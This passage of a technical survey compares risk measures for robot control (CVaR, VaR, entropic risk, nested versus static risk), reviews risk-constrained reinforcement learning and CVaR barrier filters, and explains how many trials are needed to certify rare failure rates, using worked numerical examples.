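Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt whether subadditivity and comonotone additivity suit every task. They describe a humanoid whose cost is the sum of two terms, one for leaning its torso and one for looking away from a target. The robot cannot do one task without the other, so it is unclear what it would mean to compare their joint risk with their separate risks. The two axioms make more sense for decisions about whole robots or missions, where an operator can spread the risk.

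Positive homogeneity is more controversial. Majumdar and Pavone defend it by treating scaling as a change of units, but the formula applies equally when the stakes actually grow. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, object that under a coherent measure an acceptable position stays acceptable no matter how much it is scaled up.

Suppose a robot earns 10 in 99 runs out of 100 and loses 30 in the other. Its 5 percent CVaR is −2, so the agency would ask for no deposit. If the operator multiplies all the amounts by 1,000, the CVaR becomes −2,000 and the agency still asks for nothing, although one accident now costs 30,000 and might bankrupt the owner. Entropic risk with θ = 0.1 distinguishes the two cases, giving −5.7 for the small version and about 29,950 for the large one.

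Entropic risk belongs to a wider class, the convex risk measures, which *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* (Föllmer and Schied, 2002) helped to introduce. These measures keep monotonicity and translation invariance but do not require positive homogeneity. The risk of a mixture of two positions is never higher than the corresponding weighted average of their risks. Entropic risk also correctly scores the free gain below the run that always costs 0, at −0.69 against 0 when θ = 1.

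Another argument for entropic risk is computational. According to *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025), it is the only measure that allows the kind of step-by-step recursion that ordinary reinforcement learning relies on. This matters when the robot makes a sequence of decisions. The paper adds that practitioners still often prefer VaR or CVaR.

One likely reason is that θ is hard to choose. An operator can interpret "the worst 5 percent of runs" but not θ = 0.1, whose effect depends on the units. An engineer who switches from euros to cents has to divide θ by 100 to get the same decisions. The exponential can also make the result depend almost entirely on one outcome. At θ = 0.1, the crash accounts for 99.5 percent of the expectation in A's entropic risk, although it happens in only 1 percent of runs.

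Sarykalin and colleagues note that VaR estimates are statistically more stable than CVaR estimates, and that VaR can give better results on new data when the model of the tail is poor. If A's crash really costs 1,000 instead of 100, its 5 percent CVaR rises from 20.8 to 200.8, while its VaR stays at 1. This stability may help an investor with unreliable data on extreme losses. It is a weak reason to use VaR for a robot whose main danger is the crash, since VaR is stable here only because it excludes the crash.

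### CVaR as protection against wrong probabilities

CVaR also has a second interpretation, known as its dual form. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and cost Jᵢ, then

CVaR_α(J) = max over q of Σᵢ qᵢ Jᵢ, with 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α and Σᵢ qᵢ = 1

Here an imaginary opponent replaces the probabilities p with q to make the expected cost as high as possible. The opponent may multiply any probability by at most 1/α, which is 20 for the 5 percent CVaR. For controller A, the opponent raises the chance of a crash from 1 to 20 percent, and the expected cost becomes 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1 = 20.8, the same as before. A designer who limits the 5 percent CVaR therefore also limits the expected cost under every model in which no outcome is more than 20 times as likely as the designer assumed.

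Every coherent measure is a worst expected cost of this kind, and the measures differ in which new probabilities they allow. Relative entropy is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and EVaR allows all probabilities whose relative entropy from p is at most ln(1/α). With α at 5 percent, the opponent can raise the chance of a crash to about 77 percent, which is why A scores 77.0. Entropic risk has no such limit, but it subtracts the relative entropy divided by θ from the expected cost, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing probabilities too far from p.

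None of these measures gives weight to an outcome that has zero probability in the model, because multiplying zero by 20 still gives zero. If the model of a building omits the stairs, minimising CVaR does not protect the robot from falling down them.

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) uses the dual form to deal with uncertain dynamics. It places a probability distribution over possible models of the robot's dynamics and applies a measure from Majumdar and Pavone's class to the costs that these models predict. The paper proves that this is equivalent to preparing for the worst reweighting of the models. The algorithm does not have to search for that reweighting, and it needs data from only one training environment. In simulated control tasks with safety constraints, the trained policies performed well and safely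 across a range of altered test environments.

The method applies a risk measure to uncertainty about which model is right, but it takes ordinary averages over chance events within each model. If every model gives a manoeuvre a 1 percent chance of a crash, the method gives that crash no extra weight. A designer who worries about A's crash would have to apply a risk measure to the chance events too.

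### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The definition of CVaR is awkward to optimise, because it depends on the VaR, which changes whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that avoids computing the VaR first:

CVaR_α(J) = min over z of { z + (1/α) E[max(0, J − z)] }

Here z is a trial value for the start of the tail, and the expectation covers only the part of each cost above z. Raising z by a small amount d increases the first term by d and reduces the second by d × Pr(J > z)/α. The total therefore falls as long as more than a share α of runs cost more than z, so the minimum lies at the VaR. For controller A with α = 0.05, the expression is 39.8 at z = 0, 20.8 at z = 1 and 60 at z = 50. The minimum is the CVaR, 20.8, and the z that achieves it is the VaR, 1.

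In practice, the engineer replaces the expectation with an average over N sampled runs:

z + (1/(αN)) Σₖ max(0, Jₖ − z)

A computer can then adjust the policy and z together. If every run's cost is a convex function of the settings, meaning that it never curves downwards, the whole expression is convex too, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one. If the costs are linear in the settings, as in Rockafellar and Uryasev's investment portfolios, and the constraints are linear too, the problem becomes a linear program. By contrast, VaR calculated from samples can have many local minima.

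A neural network policy lacks this advantage, since its cost is generally not convex in the network's weights. Training can still reduce the expression step by step, but it may not find the best policy. Each step also uses little of the data, because only runs that cost more than z affect how the policy changes. With 1,000 sampled runs and z near the 5 percent VaR, that is only about 50 runs.

### The cost scale and the tail fraction

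Choosing CVaR does not settle which controller is better. If A's crash costs c instead of 100, and α is at least 0.01, its CVaR is 1 + 0.01(c − 1)/α. This is below B's cost of 3 whenever c is less than 1 + 200α:

| Tail fraction | A has the lower CVaR if a crash costs less than |
|---|---|
| 1 (expected cost) | 201 |
| 0.5 | 101 |
| 0.05 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 3 |

A designer who sets the crash penalty at 10 and minimises the 5 percent CVaR will therefore choose A, with a score of 2.8. One who sets it at 250 and minimises the plain average will choose B. In this example, raising the penalty has the same effect as lowering the tail fraction.

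Majumdar and Pavone warn that a robot can behave irrationally if its designer keeps expected cost as the measure to minimise and reshapes the cost function to make the robot more cautious. They also ask for costs to be expressed in money, so that each has a tangible value. Repairs and delays have market prices, but an injury to a pedestrian has no obvious price, and no risk measure can supply one.

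The right tail fraction depends on how likely the accident is. If A crashed in 1 run out of 1,000, still at a cost of 100, its 5 percent CVaR would be 2.98, just below B's, because the tail would also include 49 ordinary runs. Its 1 percent CVaR would be 10.9, so a robot minimising that would choose B. A much smaller fraction would make the robot useless, because CVaR then becomes the worst-case cost, and a car that minimised the worst case would stay parked.

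Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning the measure from how people judge risks in the same application. That could help set the tail fraction for familiar hazards, but people have little experience of accidents that happen once in thousands of runs. Test data on rare outcomes are also scarce, since only 10 of 1,000 test runs fall in the worst 1 percent.

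## What changes when risk is minimised over a whole run?

A robot makes many decisions during a run, so a designer who wants to minimise CVaR has to decide when to apply it. Static risk applies the measure once, to the total cost of the run. Nested risk applies it again at every step, to the cost of that step plus the risk of everything that follows. Without discounting, Akella and colleagues write nested risk as

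ρ₀(C₀ + ρ₁(C₁ + ρ₂(C₂ + …)))

where Cₖ is the cost of step k and ρₖ is the risk measure applied at that step. If every ρₖ is the plain average, the result is simply the expected total cost. With CVaR, static and nested risk can differ widely.

### Two numbers for one robot

Suppose a robot fails with probability 0.001 at each of 100 steps, and a failure ends the run with a loss of 1. The robot's chance of failing during the run is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 percent. With α = 0.1, the static CVaR is the average loss over the worst 10 percent of runs. These include all the failures, so the static CVaR is 0.095/0.1 = 0.95.

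The nested version works backwards from the last step. If Vₖ is the risk from step k onwards, each step multiplies the chance of an immediate failure by 1/α = 10:

Vₖ = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 Vₖ₊₁

Over 100 steps this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63, which would be the chance of failure for a robot ten times as likely to fail at every step. This robot's own chance of failure is the static figure, 0.95, multiplied by α.

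Nested risk is lower than static risk here, but it can also be far higher. Suppose a vehicle crosses 100 patches of rough ground, and on each patch it has a 10 percent chance of a wheel slip that delays it by one minute. If the slips are independent, the average total delay is 10 minutes and the static CVaR is about 15.5 minutes. The nested CVaR adds up the average delay in the worst 10 percent of outcomes on each patch, which gives 100 minutes. A delay that long requires a slip on every patch, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But if the slips share one cause, such as rain that makes the vehicle slip on every patch one day in ten, both measures correctly give 100 minutes. Engineers therefore need to know whether slips on different patches tend to occur together before they add up the risks.

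The imaginary opponent from CVaR's dual form explains both results. Under static risk, it can make a whole run at most ten times as likely. Under nested risk, it can make each step's outcome up to ten times as likely, so over 100 steps it can multiply the probability of a run by up to 10¹⁰⁰. However, the nested opponent can't raise the chance of failure at a single step more than tenfold, while the static opponent can. In the first example, the static opponent raises the chance of failure at the last step from 0.1 percent to about 16 percent.

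### A plan that the robot would reject halfway

*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) calls a policy time consistent if the rest of the policy is still optimal at every stage, given everything that has happened so far. A policy that minimises static CVaR can fail this condition, even in a decision with only two stages.

A delivery robot finds its corridor clear with probability 0.9, and the run then costs 1. Otherwise a trolley blocks the way. The robot can take a detour, for a total cost of 10, or squeeze past, for a total cost of 2 with probability 0.9 and 50 with probability 0.1. With α = 0.1, the two options score as follows:

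| Choice at the trolley | 10 percent CVaR at the start | 10 percent CVaR at the trolley |
|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 6.8 | 50 |
| Take the detour | 10 | 10 |

At the start, the worst 10 percent of runs are exactly those with a trolley, so the static CVaR is their average cost and the robot plans to squeeze past. Once the robot reaches the trolley, runs without one are no longer possible. The worst 10 percent of the remaining outcomes are collisions, so the robot now prefers the detour.

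This matters because many robots replan several times a second. A robot that recalculates the static CVaR each time will take the detour, so the 6.8 it calculated at the start is for a plan it never carries out. A robot that minimises nested risk avoids this conflict because it works out the choice at the trolley first. It chooses the detour, calculates a risk of 10 at the start, and keeps to the plan. But the detour raises the average cost of the worst tenth of runs, so a designer here cannot have both a plan the robot keeps to and the lowest static CVaR.

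*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), a finance paper, describes the static approach as precommitment to an initial strategy. It also cites a result by Godin that static CVaR is time consistent if the tail fraction may change during the run, though the right sequence of fractions is hard to work out. It is easy in the trolley example because every run with a trolley is already in the worst 10 percent. Once a trolley appears, the fraction rises from 0.1 to 1 and the robot should minimise the plain average from then on. An operator who looks at the record of all runs may accept that, but someone standing next to the trolley probably would not, because their chance of a collision is 10 percent however often other corridors are clear.

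Nested risk also suits ordinary reinforcement learning, which computes the value of each state from the value of the next. Queeney and Benosman use this form for uncertainty about the robot's dynamics, applying the risk measure at every step. They assume that this uncertainty is independent across state-action pairs. That assumption fails on a wet floor, where a robot that slips in one place will probably slip in the next.

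### Keeping track of the remaining budget

A robot can follow a static plan consistently if its state includes how much cost it can still incur. For a fixed trial value z in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, the robot minimises the average of max(0, J − z), where J is the total cost of the run. This is an ordinary planning problem once the state includes the remaining budget, which is z minus the cost so far. The designer repeats the calculation for different values of z and keeps the best result.

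With z = 1, squeezing past the trolley exceeds the budget by 5.8 on average and the detour exceeds it by 9, so the robot squeezes past. With z = 10, squeezing past exceeds the budget by 4 on average and the detour stays within it, so the robot takes the detour. The formula gives a lower CVaR for z = 1 (6.8) than for z = 10 (10), so z = 1 is better. If the robot reaches the trolley with this budget and recalculates its average excess, it will still choose to squeeze past.

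However, the budget adds a continuous coordinate with no natural upper limit to the state, so planning requires a lot of computation. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed tracking the current tail fraction instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. When the robot moves to a new state, their method multiplies the fraction by the factor the opponent applied to that state's probability. At the trolley, the fraction becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1, as before. Many later algorithms adopted the idea.

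*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that this method evaluates a fixed policy correctly but can fail when it is also used to find the best one. In the paper's example, a coin toss leads either to a reward of 10 points or to a choice between 0 points and a gamble that loses 50 points with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. With α = 0.5, the safe choice averages 0 over the worst half of runs and the gamble averages −14. The best possible value is therefore 0, but the method gives 4.

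The error arises because the method lets the robot choose its action after seeing how much weight the opponent puts on each result of the coin toss. If the result that leads to the choice between 0 and the gamble has a weight below 0.6, the robot takes the 0 and averages more than 4. If the weight is above 0.6, the robot gambles and again averages more than 4. A real robot has to settle its policy first, and the opponent can then choose the weight that hurts that policy most. Hau and colleagues prove that a finer grid of tail fractions does not remove the error. Methods that track the accumulated cost or reward are unaffected.

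Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, examine a version with three actions. With α = 0.5, the method selects an action that is best only when α is below 0.375. They also prove that the value it computes for a policy is never worse than the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. In their example, three different starting levels of caution lead to the same state with the same current tail fraction, but each requires a different action, so a single policy cannot serve every level as hoped. They recommend training a separate policy for each level.

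### Training with a multiplier and a critic

For a neural network policy, designers usually put CVaR in a constraint: maximise the reward, subject to CVaR_α(J) ≤ b. Training turns this into a single objective,

expected reward − λ (CVaR_α(J) − b)

where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier, a price for exceeding the limit. Training raises λ while the policy breaks the limit and lowers it when there is room to spare. This is a Level I method in Brunke and colleagues' classification, since the policy can break the limit during training, and afterwards meets it only if training has converged and the estimates of CVaR are accurate.

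*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a multiplier to train a wheeled robot to drive to a goal among obstacles. Every step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle adds 1 to the run's cost, and at 0.4 metres the run ends as a collision. The 10 percent CVaR of the total cost (level 0.9 in the paper's notation) must be at most 10. The paper's method, VIA, gives the policy the remaining budget as an extra input. The budget starts at an estimate of the VaR. Training raises this estimate if the total cost reaches it in more than 10 percent of recent runs, and lowers it if fewer do.

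VIA also changes the critic, the network that predicts how much cost will follow an action. Instead of the average cost, which an ordinary critic predicts, VIA's critic predicts a series of quantiles, such as the cost that 90 percent of runs stay below. To learn that quantile, training penalises an underestimate about nine times as heavily as an equal overestimate. The average of the predicted quantiles above the remaining budget indicates how bad the tail is. Some earlier methods assume that costs are normally distributed, which can badly underestimate the tail when crashes are rare. For controller A in the previous section, a normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a 1 percent CVaR of about 28, but the true value is 100.

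VIA does not strictly enforce its stated constraint, because its multiplier responds to the estimated VaR plus the average cost rather than to the CVaR. If 2 percent of runs cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, that sum is 2, which is well below the limit of 10, but the 10 percent CVaR is 20.

### Why tail training stalls

CVaR training discards most of its data. It can also miss a good strategy, because successful runs are not in the tail. Greenberg and colleagues named this second problem "blindness to success" in 2022.

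Suppose that during training a policy drives through a crowd in 95 percent of runs and takes a detour in the other 5 percent. Driving through the crowd leads to a crash 10 percent of the time, with a cost of 100, and otherwise has a cost of 1. The detour always has a cost of 3. Always taking the detour would reduce the 5 percent CVaR from 100 to 3. But 9.5 percent of all runs end in a crash, so the worst 5 percent are all crashes with the same cost. The CVaR stays at 100 until the policy takes the detour in more than half of its runs, so until then training gets no signal that the detour is better.

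With α = 0.2, the tail also includes runs without a crash, and the CVaR falls as soon as the policy takes the detour more often. Greenberg and colleagues therefore start with a large tail fraction and reduce it gradually. They also sample difficult conditions more often to waste less data.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons why estimates of rare costs are unstable during training. The distribution of costs shifts with every policy update, and the data are correlated, so they contain less information than the same number of independent samples would. The paper's algorithm compares the costs of recent runs with a reference distribution that the user considers safe, rather than fitting the tail, and stops improving the reward whenever the two differ too much. In simulated control tasks, this reduced the number and severity of violations during training.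 But the comparison treats all costs above the limit as equal, so it shares VaR's main weakness.

### A navigation study in simulation and on a robot

He and colleagues tested VIA in a simulated arena of 10 by 10 metres with eight obstacles. They trained every method with five random seeds and adapted all of them to the same basic algorithm, TD3:

| Method | What it limits | Collisions (%) | Average cost |
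|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 15.0 ± 7.6 | – |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Average cost | 36.0 ± 4.9 | 3.52 |
| RCPO | Average cost | 4.0 ± 4.9 | 1.17 |
| WCSAC | CVaR, assuming normal costs | 12.0 ± 7.5 | 1.79 |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 24.0 ± 4.9 | 3.22 |
| VIA | CVaR | 1.7 ± 4.9 | 1.52 |

VIA had the fewest collisions, although RCPO had a lower average cost. He and colleagues attribute VIA's advantage to its focus on the tail. The table only partly supports this, since both of the other CVaR methods did worse than RCPO, and one collided more often than the policy with no limit. How a method estimates and enforces its limit seems to matter at least as much as whether the limit is on the average or the CVaR.

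They also varied VIA's tail fraction. The collision rate was 12 percent when the fraction covered the worst 90 percent of runs, 10 percent for the worst half and 1.7 percent for the worst tenth. Success rose from 86 to 98.3 percent, so more caution did not make the robot less useful here. The exact value of the lowest collision rate is uncertain, however, because its spread is nearly three times the rate.

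The most cautious policy then drove a physical Clearpath Jackal robot in a laboratory laid out like the simulation. It collided in 8 percent of 500 trials, nearly five times the simulated rate. He and colleagues attribute the increase partly to sensor noise and motor delays. They report real-world collision rates only for this policy, so the trials show how well it transfers but not whether a smaller tail fraction makes a real robot safer.

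A separate check after training tested for the effects of sensor errors. For each state the robot visited, a program calculated bounds on the actions the network could choose if every input were wrong by up to 0.01. It then simulated nine actions within these bounds for one control interval and counted the state as safe if none led to a collision. The bounds are guaranteed, but the collision test covers only a sample of actions, and He and colleagues state that it does not prove the closed loop safe. The share of safe states was 99.1 percent in simulation and 99.2 percent on the real robot, so this measure did not reflect the large rise in collisions.

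### Filtering actions with a CVaR barrier function

A barrier function can correct a policy's actions while the robot is moving. It is a function h of the state that is positive when the robot is safe, for example the squared distance to an obstacle minus the square of the smallest allowed distance. If ḣ is the rate at which h changes, a filter allows only actions for which

H = ḣ + a h ≥ 0

where a is a positive constant. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. When the obstacle's movement is uncertain, H is uncertain too. A CVaR barrier function then requires that the average of H over its worst share β of outcomes is at least zero. If H is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the condition for β = 0.05 is μ ≥ 2.06σ.

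Suppose the centres of a robot and a pedestrian are 2 metres apart and must stay at least 0.8 metres apart, so h = 2² − 0.8² = 3.36. If they approach each other at speed v, then ḣ = −4v. With a = 1 and no uncertainty, the filter allows any v up to 0.84 metres per second. If the pedestrian's speed has a standard deviation of 0.2, then σ = 0.8 and the limit falls to 0.43 for β = 0.05, or 0.68 for β = 0.5. If the policy's action would exceed the limit, the filter replaces it with the closest allowed action.

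In *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the policy learns to set the filter as well as to drive. For each obstacle it chooses β and an extra safety distance, and training takes into account how the filter will change the action. Wang and colleagues tested it in simulation among 20 moving obstacles, with 500 runs per method:

| Method | Reached the goal (%) | Collided (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter that ignores uncertainty | 57.0 | 43.0 |
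| CVaR barrier filter, fixed β | 54.6 | 45.4 |
| Learned policy without a filter | 58.2 | 41.8 |
| Learned policy, filter added after training | 65.0 | 35.0 |
| BarrierNet (trained with a filter that ignores uncertainty) | 83.2 | 16.2 |
| DiffCVaR | 97.0 | 2.6 |

The CVaR filter with a fixed β did no better than the filter that ignores uncertainty. According to Wang and colleagues, such methods often fail in dense crowds because no action satisfies all the constraints. Further tests suggest that each part of DiffCVaR contributes to its advantage. Without any filter, its network collided in 19.6 percent of runs, far fewer than the simpler learned policy in the table. Adding the filter with fixed settings reduced this to 14.4 percent. Letting the policy adjust the safety distance reduced it to 7.6 percent, and letting it also divide the risk among the obstacles reduced it to 2.6 percent. With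 30 obstacles, DiffCVaR collided in 7.8 percent of runs, against 51.8 percent for the policy with a filter added after training, but its successful runs took about two and a half times as long.

DiffCVaR also comes with a theorem about the whole run. If the values of β for all obstacles add up to at most β_total at every step, the robot stays safe for K steps with probability at least

(1 − β_total)ᴷ

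The condition also has to hold between decisions, and an engineer can check this with a Lipschitz constant. If H can change by at most L per second and decisions are Δt seconds apart, H must be at least LΔt at each decision.

The theorem's guarantee is far too weak to explain the 97 percent success rate. Wang and colleagues set β_total to 0.5, and an average successful run takes about 69 steps. With these values, the simple formula guarantees a safe run with a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻²¹, and even the paper's tighter version raises this to only about 2 × 10⁻⁷. For the simple formula to guarantee 97 percent, β_total would have to be about 0.0004, which would make the filter much more restrictive.

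The tested filter also departs from the theorem's conditions. It covers only the three nearest obstacles, and it may relax a constraint when no action satisfies them all. The simulator gave the filter the true distribution of the obstacles' movements, which a real robot would have to predict from its sensors.

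## How many trials does a claim about rare failures need?

DiffCVaR collided in 2.6 percent of 500 simulated runs, but an operator would want to know how often it will collide in new runs. Statisticians call the expected loss on new cases the true risk and the average loss over the recorded cases the empirical risk.

If a failed run has a loss of 1 and any other run a loss of 0, the true risk is the probability of failure and the empirical risk is the share of test runs that failed. These can differ greatly when failures are rare. Controller A, which crashes in 1 run out of 100, has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 test runs without a crash, which would make its empirical risk zero.

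### Tests without a failure

Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. It completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who wants 95 percent confidence rules out every p that would make such a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The highest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the results for typical test sizes. After 20 clean trials the failure rate could still be 13.9 percent, and after 50 it could be 5.8 percent. Solving the equation for n gives the number of clean runs that a claim needs:

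| Claimed failure rate | Clean runs needed | Testing time at 5 minutes per run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 104 days |
| Below 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 28 years |

The 95 percent describes the test rather than the robot. A robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass the 2,995-run test only 5 percent of the time. The test also often rejects robots that are safer than the claim requires. A robot that fails half as often as the claim allows has only a 22 percent chance of passing, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74 percent chance.

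If some runs fail, the engineer can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *CORE-RL* (2026) applies to trained policies. After k failures in n runs, the bound is the failure rate at which the chance of k or fewer failures would be 5 percent. A claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 needs about 4,740 runs if one fails and about 6,300 if two fail.

The engineer has to choose the number of runs before testing starts. Suppose the robot fails once in the first 2,995 runs and the engineer then extends the test to 4,740. This gives a robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 a second chance to pass, which raises its total chance of passing from 5 to 7.6 percent. Sequential tests correct for repeated looks at the data. *Physical AI* describes a sequential test that compares two policies using up to 32 percent fewer trials than other equally accurate methods.

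### Verifying a risk measure by sampling

The same reasoning gives a bound on the value at risk. The highest cost in N independent runs is below VaR_α only if every run costs less than VaR_α, and the probability of that is at most (1 − α)ᴺ. The highest observed cost is therefore an upper bound on VaR_α with confidence

1 − (1 − α)ᴺ

In an example from Akella and colleagues, a four-legged robot had to avoid four randomly placed obstacles for 150 time steps. It stayed safe in all 50 sampled runs, which gives 99.5 percent confidence that it stays safe in at least 90 percent of runs. For two other controllers, the researchers calculated bounds on the worst 1 percent from 300 runs each, and both bounds held when checked against 20,000 runs.

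This method uses only the single worst run. Another method bounds the whole distribution of costs at once, using the fact that the observed share of runs below any cost differs from the true share by at most

√(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, this margin is 4.3 percentage points. To bound the 5 percent VaR, the engineer then has to take a cost that only about 7 of the 1,000 runs exceeded. The method gives no bound at all on the 1 percent VaR until there are more than 18,000 runs.

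Bounds of this kind can still change which controller looks better. Akella and colleagues describe two neural network controllers, one using a barrier function and one imitating an expert, that each steered a simulated car through a left turn 1,000 times. The barrier controller kept closer to the middle of the lane on average, but it stayed in its lane in 86.3 percent of runs, compared with 97.5 percent for the imitator. The barrier controller's bound on the 5 percent VaR was also much worse.

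### Tails and unlimited costs

CVaR over the worst 1 percent of runs needs more data than an ordinary average because it uses only 10 of 1,000 runs. If costs vary as much in the tail as they do overall, the average over these 10 runs has ten times the standard error of the average over all 1,000. In practice, tail costs often vary more.

A more basic problem is that the worst outcome may not be in the data. Suppose a robot completes 1,000 runs, each with a cost of 1. It could still have a 1 in 1,000 chance per run of an accident with cost c, since a robot with that accident rate has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 runs without one. Its 1 percent CVaR would then be 0.9 + 0.1c, which has no upper limit if c has none.

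If no run can have a cost above a known cap b, the zero-failure bound also gives an upper limit on the CVaR. With 95 percent confidence, at most 0.3 percent of runs have a cost above 1, so the 1 percent CVaR is at most about 0.7 + 0.3b. This limit is about 31 for a cap of 100 and 3,000 for a cap of 10,000. It depends almost entirely on the cap, although no test run came near it.

More general bounds also require a cap on cost. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) restates a bound, based on work by Thomas and Learned-Miller, that uses all the observed costs. For the worst 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, this bound equals the cap when there are fewer than about 15,000 runs.

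The alternative is to assume something about the shape of the cost distribution. In *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk*, Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues (2018) derive a bound for costs with no upper limit, provided that the probability of a high cost falls at least exponentially as the cost increases. This assumption is doubtful for a delivery robot, because the costs of a delay of a few minutes and a collision with a child do not follow one smooth distribution. Test runs without collisions cannot show whether the assumption holds.

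### PAC-Bayes control

The zero-failure bound applies to one policy that the engineer chose before the test. Suppose the engineer instead runs 50 policies 20 times each and keeps one that had no failures. If every policy has a failure rate of 13.9 percent, each has a 5 percent chance of no failures, but there is a 92 percent chance that at least one will have none. Training causes the same problem on a larger scale, because it compares many more policies on the same cases.

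PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") include a penalty for this selection. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, apply them to robots that have to work in new environments, such as unfamiliar obstacle courses. Before seeing any data, the engineer chooses a prior P₀, which is a probability distribution over policies. Training on N environments then produces a new distribution P, from which the robot draws its policy at random. If all costs lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

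C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N))

C(P) is the expected cost in new environments, Ĉ(P) is the average cost in the training environments, and KL(P‖P₀) is the relative entropy between the two distributions. The relative entropy is low if training has hardly changed the prior and high if it has picked out a few policies that fit the data. With 50 equally likely policies, choosing one gives a relative entropy of ln 50, or 3.9. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.08.

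Majumdar and colleagues tested a tighter version of the bound on a simulated wheeled robot that had to avoid between 20 and 40 cylinders. They estimated the true collision rate from 100,000 further environments:

| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

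These guarantees are useful for a robot that collides in 8 percent of runs, but showing that failures are much rarer takes far more data. Even with no failures in training and no change from the prior, the tighter bound needs about 8,200 environments to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence, compared with 2,995 runs for a policy chosen in advance.

The bound covers the average over new environments from the training distribution, not each environment separately. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) extends the approach to CVaR, again for costs between 0 and 1. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) combines PAC-Bayesian bounds with neural networks whose structure keeps the closed loop stable.

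Majumdar and colleagues trained a small drone's policy in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6 percent. In a hardware test, the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, or 90 percent. This agrees with the guarantee but does not confirm it, because the Clopper–Pearson bound allows for a true success rate as low as 72 percent.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction calibrates a threshold on runs held back for the purpose. Each run receives a score, for example the largest error that the robot's obstacle detector made. If the N calibration runs and the next run are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the next score is equally likely to take any rank among all N + 1. The threshold is the calibration score with rank

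k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. The next score is at or below this threshold with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the distribution of scores. With 99 calibration runs and ε = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th lowest score.

The smallest ε that N runs can support is 1/(N + 1), so 999 runs are enough for an ε of 1 in 1,000. This is a third of what the zero-failure bound requires, but the guarantee is weaker because it averages over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. The one set actually collected may be unusually favourable. To have high confidence in the threshold from that set, the engineer has to aim for a lower ε. With 400 calibration runs, the engineer has to set ε to about 11 percent to be 99 percent sure that the failure rate is below 15 percent.

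Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, use this stricter version for a four-legged robot that walks between chairs. A neural network draws a box around each chair it detects. For each calibration room, they calculate how much the boxes must grow to contain all the chairs from every position the robot might take. To guarantee safety in 85 percent of new rooms, they have to enlarge the boxes by 0.73 metres.

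Dixit and colleagues then tested the real robot in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs. It was safe in 90 percent of them, while a version calibrated on the average error over positions collided in half. The comparison is strong evidence that the calibration method matters, but weaker evidence for the guarantee, since three failures in 30 trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 24 percent. They also calibrated in simulation and assume that the obstacles do not move.

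In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), Feldman, Vincent and colleagues calibrate a warning system instead. A person watches the robot and stops any run that looks unsafe. The system stores the state in which each of these runs ended, and later raises an alarm when the robot comes within a calibrated distance of a stored state. On average, it misses at most a share ε of unsafe runs. They labelled 200 simulated flights of a quadcopter that flies through a gate using camera images, and 45 of the flights were unsafe. Over 20 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed below ε for every image representation they tried.

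### When the assumptions fail

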